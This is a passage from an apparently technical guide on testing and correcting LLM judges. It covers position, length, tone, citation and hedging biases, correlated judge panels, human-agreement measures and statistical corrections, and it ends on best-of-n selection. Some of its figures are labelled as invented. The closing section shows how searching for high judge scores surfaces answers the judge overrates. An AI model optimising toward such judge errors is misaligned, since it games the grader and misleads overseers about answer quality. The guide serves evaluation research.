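Random sampling changes some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. When Lukassen and colleagues sent each pair twice, the 2026 judges repeated 90.7–98.2% of their verdicts on ordinary user questions and 97.4–99.6% on questions with definite answers.

A bias test has to subtract this background variation. Let CR be the share of verdicts that survive a plain repeat and RR the share that survive the researcher's change. The excess,

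E = CR − RR

is the share of verdicts that the change itself has altered. If 95% of verdicts survive a repeat and 85% survive an added citation (invented figures), the citation has altered about 10%. For a pointwise judge, the researcher can compare the average change in score after an edit with the average change after a repeat.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judge models and 541,000 judgments, found that high consistency across repeated calls often hid a severe order bias. Lukassen and colleagues found the same in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Six of the eight they tested repeated over 99.7% of their verdicts on user questions, yet all eight favoured answers because of their position.

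### Swapping the order

A pairwise judge may prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. This fault has shrunk the most. In the October tests, beyond what chance would explain, swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of the verdicts from the two older judges, but at most 6% for any of the 2026 language models. The typed decision models still reached 24%, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

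Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from models A and B twice, once in each order. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, choosing A's in 42 and B's in 28. Of the other 30 pairs, it picks whichever answer comes first in 24 and whichever comes second in 6.

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 42 + 24 = 66 | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| A shown second | 42 + 6 = 48 | 28 + 24 = 52 |

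A researcher who had used only one order would have declared A a clear winner or a narrow loser, depending on the order.

The judge almost certainly leans towards the first answer. Of the 30 inconsistent pairs, 24 favoured the first answer and 6 the second, and a judge with no such lean would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 700 tests. Random variation should favour each position about equally often, so if the 6 pairs that favoured the second answer are due to chance, about 6 of the other 24 are too. That leaves perhaps 18 pairs due to order. To check, the researcher can repeat the calls without swapping the answers and see whether about 12 verdicts change.

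A judge that picked at random would give about 50 consistent verdicts, so the 70 here are less reassuring than they look. They may also be wrong, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent even when the longer answer was worse.

The simplest way to score the 30 inconsistent pairs is to count each as a tie, worth half a win to each side. A then has 42 + 15 = 57 wins, which is also the average of its wins in the two orders, 66 and 48. Dropping those pairs would give A a 60% win rate and leave only the pairs that were easiest for the judge. A third call doesn't resolve the inconsistency, because it also has to show the answers in some order. If the judge gives scores or probabilities, averaging them across the two orders keeps more information than counting ties.

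Cai and colleagues instead estimate the order effect, b, separately. The log-odds that the judge picks A are s + b when A comes first and s − b when it comes second, so b is half the difference. Treating the 100 pairs as one contest repeated 100 times gives a b of about 0.37, so the first of two equally good answers would win 59% of the time.

A researcher can also test for position bias by showing the judge two copies of the same answer, since any consistent preference must come from position. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses cloned answers in this way but argues that showing a judge is useful takes separate evidence. In its study of 102 items, the judge passed every clone test but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

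### Length, layout and tone

Older judges tended to prefer long answers. *Reliability without Validity* reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its models, far less than studies found in 2023. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the bias has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges from 2026 penalized it, often so heavily that they rejected the better answer.

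A judge of truth-seeking may have good reason to prefer shorter answers, since length can hide confusion. But the preference is a fault if the judge mistakes necessary explanation for padding. To test for this, a researcher can write a longer and a shorter version of each answer with the same claims, and have a person confirm that nothing of substance has changed.

In a pairwise test, the padding should go on the better answer in half the pairs and on the worse answer in the rest. If only the worse answers are padded, a judge biased against padding will look accurate.

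Tone still strongly affects judges' verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the rewrites swayed the 2026 judges at least as much as the older judges. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be justified.

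### Cited authority

An invented citation can make an answer look well supported without adding any evidence. CALM's researchers described judges as trusting such citations, but the typed decision models marked down answers that had them. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41% when the better one did. The rise doesn't show better judgment, because the model was marking down the cited answer in both cases. The 2026 language models also became less likely to choose the better answer when it had an invented citation.

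Some of the references looked implausible, so distrust may have been reasonable, and the experiment included no real ones. For truth-seeking, it would be more useful to compare three versions of an answer:

| Version of the answer about Copernicus | What a sound judge should do |
|---|---|
| Argues that the system fits past observations | Grade the argument |
| Adds the planetary tables that show the fit | Raise the grade if the tables support the claim |
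| Adds that a famous cardinal agrees | Leave the grade alone |

A judge that raises the grade for both additions is rewarding answers for looking scholarly, while one that lowers it for both will make models less likely to show their evidence.

Telling the 2026 language models that 60–90% of people preferred the worse answer didn't sway any of them enough to count as a bias. This is encouraging for a judge that has to recognise parroting, but the test can't detect majority opinions the judge absorbed in training.

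### Hedged and confident wording

Of these faults, a bias against expressed uncertainty is the most damaging to truth-seeking. A judge may treat "might" as a sign that the writer doesn't know the subject, when it could equally show that the writer has weighed the evidence.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding only phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers. In one part, judges had to say whether an answer was correct, with a reference answer in front of them. Here are the results of two judges on answers from GPT-4:

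| Judge | Wording | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 95.0% | 46.8% |
| | Confident | 90.1% | 61.6% |
| | Hedged | 47.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Plain | 94.8% | 67.9% |
| | Confident | 94.4% | 73.7% |
| | Hedged | 91.8% | 76.2% |

Hedging made both judges stricter. If we treat wrong answers as the flaws to detect, the larger model's d′ stays at about 2.1, so hedging only moved its threshold. The smaller model's d′ falls from 1.57 to 1.08, so it also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

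In another experiment in the same paper, adding expressions of uncertainty to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the judge models' preferences to a weaker model's answers. Human graders judged by correctness and showed no such bias. All five judge models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones were less sensitive, so current judges may do better, but confirming that would take a new test.

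Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, found a similar effect on graded quality. Seven models used a five-point scale to score answers to job-interview questions, each written in a hedged and a confident version with the same content. The hedged versions averaged 2.61, about 20% lower than the confident versions' 3.28. (The abstract's figure of 25.6% is roughly how much higher the confident scores were.) An interviewer might fairly read hedging as a lack of knowledge, but Kharchenko and colleagues note that hedging is more respected in science.

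Suppose a judge of truth-seeking took the same 0.67 points off any answer that admits uncertainty. Such an answer would get 3.3 if it deserved a 4.0, and would score below a bluff that deserves 3.5.

A researcher can test for this by changing only the hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has word lists to start from, with hedges such as "perhaps", "possibly" and "seems" and confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely". The test needs some claims that the evidence settles and some that it leaves open, because the right response differs. In these invented results, both judges grade claims made in 1543:

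| Claim | Wording | Sound judge | Hedge-averse judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round (settled) | Flat | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| | Hedged | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| The Earth goes round the Sun (open) | Flat | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| | Hedged | 4.2 | 3.2 |

On the settled claim, the two judges look identical. Only the open claim shows that one of them marks down every hedge.

Rewarding every hedge would be just as bad, since a model could then raise its score by adding "perhaps" to everything. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the phrases models use to express confidence don't reliably show how often they are right. The rubric should therefore have the judge check whether the stated uncertainty fits the evidence in the answer.

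### Over-caution on contested topics

A judge model used to detect over-optimization for acceptability has usually been trained to please users in much the same way as the model it grades. If that training taught both models to treat evasive answers as responsible, the judge will give those answers high grades.

A model that is cautious in its own answers may not be as cautious when it grades. Radharapu and colleagues found that the models they tested were less neutral when judging arguments than when answering directly. This evidence is indirect, because picking the better of two arguments is a different task from rewarding an answer that states an awkward fact.

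A researcher can test for shared caution by pairing a sensitive question with a neutral one of the same form. For example, the project's question about an athletic game for different genders could be paired with one about people in their twenties and people in their sixties. For each question, they write a direct answer that names the relevant physical differences and an evasive one of similar length and style.

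If the direct answer scores 1.7 points higher than the evasive one on the age question but only 0.3 higher on the gender question (invented figures), the topic is probably affecting the judge's scores. People should grade all four answers too, because the topic may affect their scores in the same way. The test should also include a blunt, false answer to check whether the judge rewards bluntness regardless of the evidence.

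### Why more judges help less than it seems

An obvious remedy for one judge's faults is to ask several and take a vote. This works well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with fewer votes. Setting the expression equal to σ²/n_eff gives the effective number of independent votes:

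n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 between them are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The 0.44 is the average correlation between judges' errors in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. He used RewardBench, where the better answer is already known, so he could mark each verdict as right or wrong.

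In his main experiment, the judges labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

He then simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates as the real judges on items of similar difficulty, but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On RewardBench and two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel, though nobody could have identified that member without correct labels.

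Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence that they were right than it seems. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. Having all the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. People make correlated errors too, but Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

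Some of the counted errors may be reasonable disagreement, because people disagreed on many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Mistakes in the human grades can make r look too high when the judges are grading truth-seeking. A judge's error is its score minus the human grade, so a mistake in the human grade shifts every judge's error by the same amount. Suppose nine judges are independent and each is as noisy as the human grades. Their measured errors would still correlate at 0.5, and the formula would count them as 1.8 votes instead of nine. Kohli largely avoids this problem with 100 labels per item. A researcher with two or three graders per answer should collect more grades for a subset before concluding that the judges are redundant.

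Weak judges can still help estimate confidence. Li found that using every judge, weighted by its record on human-labelled pairs, gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate, partly because disagreement between judges helps identify difficult cases. But learning how to combine the judges requires human labels. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) found that simple ways of combining verdicts usually did better than a table with an entry for every pattern of verdicts. Seven judges on a five-point scale can produce 78,125 patterns, far more than anyone will label.

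If every member of a panel marks down hedges, the panel will reward bluffing unanimously.

### A ready-made test suite

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, offer free software from the research organisation RAND that builds many of these tests automatically. It takes a set of answers and a judge, has a language model produce altered versions, lets a person accept, edit or reject them, and reports how often the judge gives the expected grade. The alterations include:

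- blank lines, extra spaces and indentation
- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- a longer and a shorter version
- exact copies, to measure run-to-run variation
- a rewrite that breaks the rubric, so that the grade should change

The last test matters because a judge that gave every answer the same grade would pass all the others. On a benchmark about misuse of AI, the four judges caught such rewrites only 50% of the time on average.

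Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. They conclude that changes in layout disrupted the judges' grading more than changes in wording did. Their results for student essays, graded from 1 to 6, only weakly support this. The judges gave the expected grade to 35–52.5% of essays with altered layout, but to only 37.5% of exact copies, so they often missed it even when the layout was unchanged. Layout does seem to have mattered on a benchmark of harmful responses, where the figures were 50–62% for altered versions and 68% for exact copies. Most tests used about ten answers, so one answer could move a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

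The essay results also suggest that fine scales are harder for judges than yes-or-no labels. When the software generated essays to match each point on the scale, the judges' scores correlated with the intended ones at 0.90 or higher, but matched them exactly only 68% of the time. That may be good enough for ranking answers, but a pass mark set at a particular grade would be less reliable.

A researcher who grades truth-seeking would have to add tests for hedging, citations and contested topics, which the published suite lacks. People should read the altered answers before using them, because reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records of AI agents at work that the software edited to introduce violations. Text written to fool judges can also succeed, and edits to ordinary answers won't show how well a judge resists it.

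## Checking the judge against people and correcting its scores

Bias tests show which features sway a judge model, but not how closely its grades match people's on ordinary answers. To find that out, a researcher uses the human-graded answers set aside before tuning:

1. Freeze the judge, including its exact model version, prompt, few-shot examples and sampling settings.
2. Run it once on the set-aside answers.
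3. Compare its grades with the human grades, and the humans' grades with one another.
4. Correct the scores if the errors follow a pattern.
5. Report the raw and corrected results with their uncertainty.
6. Repeat the check whenever the judge model changes, even if the provider has updated it under the same name.

If the researcher rewrites the prompt after step 3, the answers used in that step become development data, and a fair check needs new answers. Human grades used to fit a correction in step 4 can't provide a fair check either. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the human labels into three parts, for choosing candidate panels of judges, fitting the correction and validating the result. Li fits the correction on half the labels and evaluates it on the other half, repeating this over 100 random splits.

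### What each measure hides

No single number shows every way in which a judge can differ from people.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | The judge marks every answer too high or too low. |
| Raw agreement | The judge gives nearly every answer the most common grade. |
| Cohen's kappa | Some errors are much larger than others. |
| Average gap with human grades | The judge gives every answer a middling grade. |
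| Correlation across models' average scores | The judge misgrades many single answers. |

Suppose people find original thought in 10 of 100 answers and the judge finds it in none. They agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is 0. On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa has another weakness, because it counts a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa fixes this by using squared gaps between grades:

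κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The right measure depends on how the researcher will use the scores. Rho is enough for ranking answers, but a researcher who sets a pass mark needs the judge to be right about which answers are above it.

The last row of the table matters most when researchers use a judge to compare models. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68.34% of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. A judge like that can still rank the chatbots correctly. Suppose people prefer model A's answer in 65% of comparisons, and the judge has a 68% chance of agreeing with people on each one, whichever model they prefer. The judge will then prefer A in 0.65 × 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.32 = 55.4% of comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, it will almost certainly put A first, but it will get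 about a third of them wrong and greatly understate A's lead.

### An example from the warm-models study

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, give a useful example of how to report a check on a judge model. They trained five models to write more warmly and found that this raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. GPT-4o marked the answers as correct or incorrect, and two of the researchers marked a random sample of 235 answers by the same criteria.

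| Pair of graders | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 95.7% | 0.917 |
| GPT-4o and the first person | 90.2% | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o and the second person | 86.0% | 0.733 |

The kappas for each pair show that GPT-4o agreed with each person less than the two people agreed with each other. The study's average kappa of 0.821 obscures this difference because it includes the human pair. The two pairs that include GPT-4o average 0.77, and the lower of their kappas has a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.82 by a standard approximation.

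GPT-4o disagreed with people on 10–14% of the answers, which is more than the 7.43-point effect. If it made the same kinds of error equally often on warm and ordinary answers, this wouldn't matter much, because the errors would mainly make the effect look smaller. But if it was stricter with warm answers, it would exaggerate the effect. Separate figures for the two groups would have settled this, but Ibrahim and colleagues report agreement only for the whole sample.

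They also checked 235 responses to harmful requests. GPT-4o agreed with each person on 91.9% of them, but the kappas differed (0.823 and 0.804) because the two people used the labels at different rates.

The main task was much easier than grading truth-seeking. GPT-4o's prompt contained a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so it mostly had to decide which one the model's answer matched. A judge of truth-seeking has no such reference answers, and human graders will agree with one another less, which lowers the noise ceiling. A kappa of 0.73 would be a very good result for grading truth-seeking.

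### How many answers to grade

The uncertainty of a correlation r depends on the number of answers n. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval. First convert r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.6:

| Answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
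| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 800 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

With 50 human-graded answers, the researcher can tell that the judge is better than random but not whether it is mediocre or good. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many answers.

These intervals assume that the answers are independent. If 200 answers come from 20 questions, a judge that misinterprets one question may misgrade all ten answers to it. The formula for correlated judges applies here too. If the judge's errors on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 answers give as much information about its average error as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71, independent ones. Human grading time is therefore better spent on new questions than on more answers to the same ones.

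### Correcting a pass rate

Many evaluations report the share of answers that pass, for example by following the evidence well enough. A judge that makes errors will usually get this share wrong even if it grades thousands of answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a correction from 1978 that was originally developed for imperfect medical tests.

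It needs two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. (This sensitivity isn't the d′ of signal detection theory.) If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate p includes good answers it rightly passes and bad ones it wrongly passes:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

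θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 70%, the corrected rate is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or about 67%.

The correction is small here only because the judge's errors nearly cancel out. The same judge would pass 42% of answers if 20% deserved to pass, and 87% if 95% did. If it passed 30%, that would mean no answer deserved to pass, because it passes 30% of bad answers.

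The researcher has to estimate both rates from human grades, and this adds uncertainty. If the judge grades n answers, and people have separately graded m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The three terms in the brackets come from the observed pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers, and people grade another 200, passing 133 and failing 67. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 57% to 76%. If the researcher treated the judge as perfect, the interval would be much narrower, from 67.2% to 72.8%, but it would exclude the corrected estimate of 66.7%.

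Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten human-graded answers of each kind, then adding labels for whichever kind adds more uncertainty. They say that about 200 labels give an interval shorter than 10 points when this judge passes 30% of answers. But with 100 labels of each kind, their own formula gives about 13 points, and getting below 10 takes roughly 360 labels.

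### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

1. The judge grades all the answers.
2. People grade a random part of them.
3. On that part, the researcher subtracts the average human grade from the judge's average.
4. The researcher subtracts this difference from the judge's average on the rest.

In the same invented example, the judge passes 70% of the 1,000 answers that only it has graded. On the other 200, it passes 140 and people pass 133, so its pass rate is 3.5 percentage points too high (7/200). Subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 66.5%. The method also works for average grades. If the judge's overall average is 3.6, but it grades 0.5 points higher than people on the answers they also graded, the corrected average is 3.1.

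*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate has no bias, however bad the judge is. Its variance is

Var(judge's grade)/n + Var(judge's grade − human grade)/m

where m is the number of human-graded answers. Many answers graded only by the judge make the first term small. The second term is small only if the judge's gap with people is similar from answer to answer, so a judge that is always half a point too generous does no harm.

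With a poor judge, the plain method can be less precise than the human grades alone. A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on human-graded answers)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the lowest variance, which is about 0.53 in the example. These are the approximate margins of error:

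| Estimate of the pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | ±2.8 points |
| 200 human grades alone | ±6.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±9.6 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 points |

The uncorrected judge gives the smallest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong value. Correcting the judge's scores by sensitivity and specificity gives a worse estimate than using the human grades alone, because this judge makes so many errors. With tuning, adding the judge's scores makes the 200 human grades as informative as about 293. This is a modest gain from 1,200 judge calls, and a judge that agreed with people more often would add more.

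The answers that people grade must be a random sample. If the researcher picks the answers that look hardest, the judge's average error on them won't match its average error on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the researcher selects comparisons without regard to earlier results. It develops a version for rankings that uses earlier results to choose which models to compare next.

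### Mapping judge scores to human scores

A researcher can estimate the grade people would have given a particular answer by fitting a function that converts the judge's scores to human ones. A corrected average doesn't provide that estimate. Fitting the function is an alternative to putting graded examples in the prompt.

Maia Polo and colleagues use a form of regression designed for ordered grades. The researcher first finds how likely the judge is to give each grade, from token probabilities or repeated samples, and converts these probabilities into one underlying score, Z_judge. The model then estimates the score behind the human grade as

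Z_human = (Z_judge − γX) / β

where X is a feature of the answer, such as its length, and γ measures how far that feature shifts the judge's scores relative to people's. The probability that a person gives a grade k in the middle of the scale is

σ(α_{k+1} − Z_human) − σ(α_k − Z_human)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the α's are the thresholds between grades. The researcher fits the α's, β and γ to the human-graded answers, and can also test whether γ differs from zero, which would mean that length affects the judge and people differently. But the correction moves scores towards people's tastes, whether or not those tastes are sound.

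Quantile matching is simpler. It gives a judge's score the human grade that has the same position in the distribution:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ returns the human grade at the same share. For instance, if the judge gives 60% of answers a 4 or lower and people give 60% of them a 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared this method with 16 others on five datasets with five-point scales. The method ranked first overall and reduced the median gap from human grades by 31%, to 0.53 points. A method based on exemplars had a slightly smaller gap, 0.52, but failed badly on one dataset.

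Correcting the scores did not make the judges better at ranking answers. The median Spearman correlation with people, pooled over the methods and datasets, was 0.494 both before and after correction. Quantile matching doesn't use which human grade belongs to which answer, so it could give a judge that graded at random the same spread of scores as the human graders. A researcher should therefore check this correlation before fitting quantile matching.

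Subasic and colleagues also looked at when to stop collecting labels. Stopping at 200 labels left the error about 5–6% above the lowest reached in the same run, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. Both limits worked better than rules for detecting when the error had levelled off. Among methods fitted all at once, using the whole pool of labels instead of a tenth of it reduced the error by only 4.3%.

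Cai and colleagues address a different problem, ranking models from pairwise votes. In their anchored approach, many judge models first establish a common ranking with scores, and human votes only determine how those scores relate to human preferences. For 20 models, the human votes then have to determine one number instead of 19 separate differences. This reduces the estimation error to about a nineteenth if the judges' common ranking is right, but more human votes can't correct a wrong ranking.

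Their adaptive approach lets the human votes change the ranking itself. It minimises

(misfit to human votes) + λ × (misfit to judge votes)

and chooses λ, which is separate from the λ in PPI++, by estimating how well each value would predict a human vote left out of the fit. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena, both approaches agreed well with held-out human rankings even with few human votes. Human votes alone couldn't always produce a usable ranking until there were 800. With only 2,000 judge votes, the anchored ranking barely improved as human votes were added, while the adaptive one did.

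| Method | Human labels | Main result | Can it change the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered regression (Maia Polo and colleagues) | Up to 80 in one test | Better accuracy and predicted probabilities than raw scores | Only with features such as length |
| Quantile matching (Subasic and colleagues) | 100–200 is a reasonable stopping point | Gap with human grades down 31% | No, apart from creating ties |
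| Anchored ranking (Cai and colleagues) | Works with fewer than 800 votes | Good rankings if the judges' common ranking is sound | Hardly, since the judges set it |
| Adaptive ranking (Cai and colleagues) | Tested up to 3,200 votes | Improves with human votes when judge votes are few | Yes |

For a single judge of truth-seeking with 100–200 human-graded answers, regression or quantile matching is the practical way to correct the scores. Each quality in the rubric should have its own map from the judge's scores to human scores. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate map for every rubric or attribute. In their comparison, no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which each item has its own rubric.

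### When corrections fail

A correction fitted on one set of answers may not suit another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, with these values of J:

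| Subject | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 |

With the same judge, changing the subject reduced J for Gemma's answers from 0.397 to 0.094, which is hard to distinguish from zero. In biology, changing the graded model had almost as large an effect. A correction fitted on astronomy questions may therefore fail on questions about consciousness or on answers from newer models.

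The pass-rate correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies errors. With J at 0.094, an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of more than ten points in the corrected rate.

Comparisons between models are especially prone to error. Suppose 60% of the answers from each of models A and B should pass. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and only 0.5 for B, because B writes more fluently. The judge then passes 66% of A's answers and 74% of B's. If the researcher corrects both scores with the rates measured on A, A gets 60% and B gets 73%, so the correction widens B's false lead from 8 points to 13.

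Fiedler found a real case of this in a biology comparison, where using one set of rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction. PPI++ did much better because it used separate human labels for each model.

Lee and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that their correction is more robust to changes in the data than prediction-powered inference. The two results rest on different assumptions. If a new set of answers contains more bad ones but the judge is as accurate as before on good answers and on bad ones, its old sensitivity and specificity still apply, but the old average difference between its scores and people's does not. If the judge's accuracy on either kind changes with a new model's answers, neither old correction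 is reliable. The researcher then needs new human labels, and collecting them for a random sample of the new answers makes prediction-powered inference valid again.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, the difference between models and the interval for that difference. The models may still differ even if this interval includes zero. With 100 good and 100 bad answers per model and the error rates from the earlier example, the margin on the difference is about ±0.15, so a researcher could easily miss a gap of 0.1.

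### Whether a judge may replace a human grader

A judge can agree fairly well with people and still be a worse grader than another person would be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test that leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. Across ten datasets, the six models tested could sometimes replace human annotators, and the prompting method affected the result.

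The original test is for datasets in which the same people grade every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it for cases where different people grade different items:

1. Draw items at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw the same number of human grades for each item.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of those human grades with the judge's.
4. Measure how well the grades agree within each panel.
5. Repeat this many times, and accept the judge if the mixed panel's agreement isn't lower than the human panel's by more than a margin set in advance.

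About 100 items were often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, depending mainly on the task.

The warm-models figures show why such a test is stricter than checking kappa alone. The two people had a kappa of 0.917, and replacing either of them with GPT-4o would have lowered it to 0.814 or 0.733. By this standard, GPT-4o was a noticeably worse grader than either person, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe these values as substantial or almost perfect agreement.

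On conceptual questions, where people agree less, a judge may pass the test more easily for the wrong reason. The test checks whether the judge preserves what the human graders have in common, and they may all be impressed by fluent parroting.

### What to report

At a minimum, a reader needs enough detail to repeat the check and judge how far the result extends. An invented report on a judge of truth-seeking could contain these entries:

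| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Dated model version, full prompt with its three examples, average of eight samples |
| Choice of judge | Best of 12 prompts on development answers, then one run on the test set |
| Test answers | 200 answers to 200 questions on ten topics, from four models |
| Human graders | Three per answer, who saw neither the model's name nor the judge's grade |
| Agreement between people | Average Spearman's rho of 0.55 between two graders |
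| Agreement with the judge | Rho of 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.68 |
| Direction of errors | Sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, with separate figures for each model and topic |
| Raw result | The judge passes 70% of 1,000 further answers |
| Corrected result | 67%, plus or minus 5.4 points, by tuned prediction-powered inference with the 200 human-graded answers |

The researcher should also publish the test answers with every human and judge grade, if the graders and the owners of the questions allow it. Other people can then calculate measures the report left out and test a new version of the judge on the same answers.

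## Using the scores to choose or train models

Comparing a judge model's grades with human grades shows how well it grades the answers that models ordinarily write. Researchers also want to use its scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a model to write better ones. Both uses search for answers that the judge scores highly, and they find answers it overrates as well as good ones. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* acknowledges that its judge's correlation with human grades might not hold when the scores are used this way.

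### Picking the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, a model answers the same question n times and a program keeps the answer with the highest judge score. Suppose LatGPT's answers about Copernicus come in four kinds (an invented illustration):

| Kind of answer | Share | Judge's score | Human grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the church's position | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| Cites the planetary tables and stops there | 30% | 3 | 3 |
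| Weighs its sources and names a test | 9% | 4 | 4 |
| Announces that it has weighed every source, but weighs only one | 1% | 5 | 3 |

This judge looks excellent because it misgrades one answer in a hundred and its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the human grades. A test set of 50 answers has about a 60% chance of containing none of its errors.

But the program keeps an answer of the last kind whenever one turns up, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

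| n | Judge's average score | Average human grade | Kept answers that the judge overrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.17 | 4% |
| 16 | 3.96 | 3.67 | 15% |
| 64 | 4.47 | 3.52 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.92 | 3.08 | 92% |

Selecting answers by the judge's score improves the human grade at first. The human grade levels off when the program has somewhere between 16 and 64 answers to choose from and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. A judge that overrated one answer in a thousand would only delay the fall, since it would happen at about ten times as many answers.

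Choosing between a few finished models is much less likely to reward the judge's errors than training a model against the judge, because ten models have only ten average scores that could be wrong. The problem returns if one of those models was trained against a similar judge.

### Training against a judge

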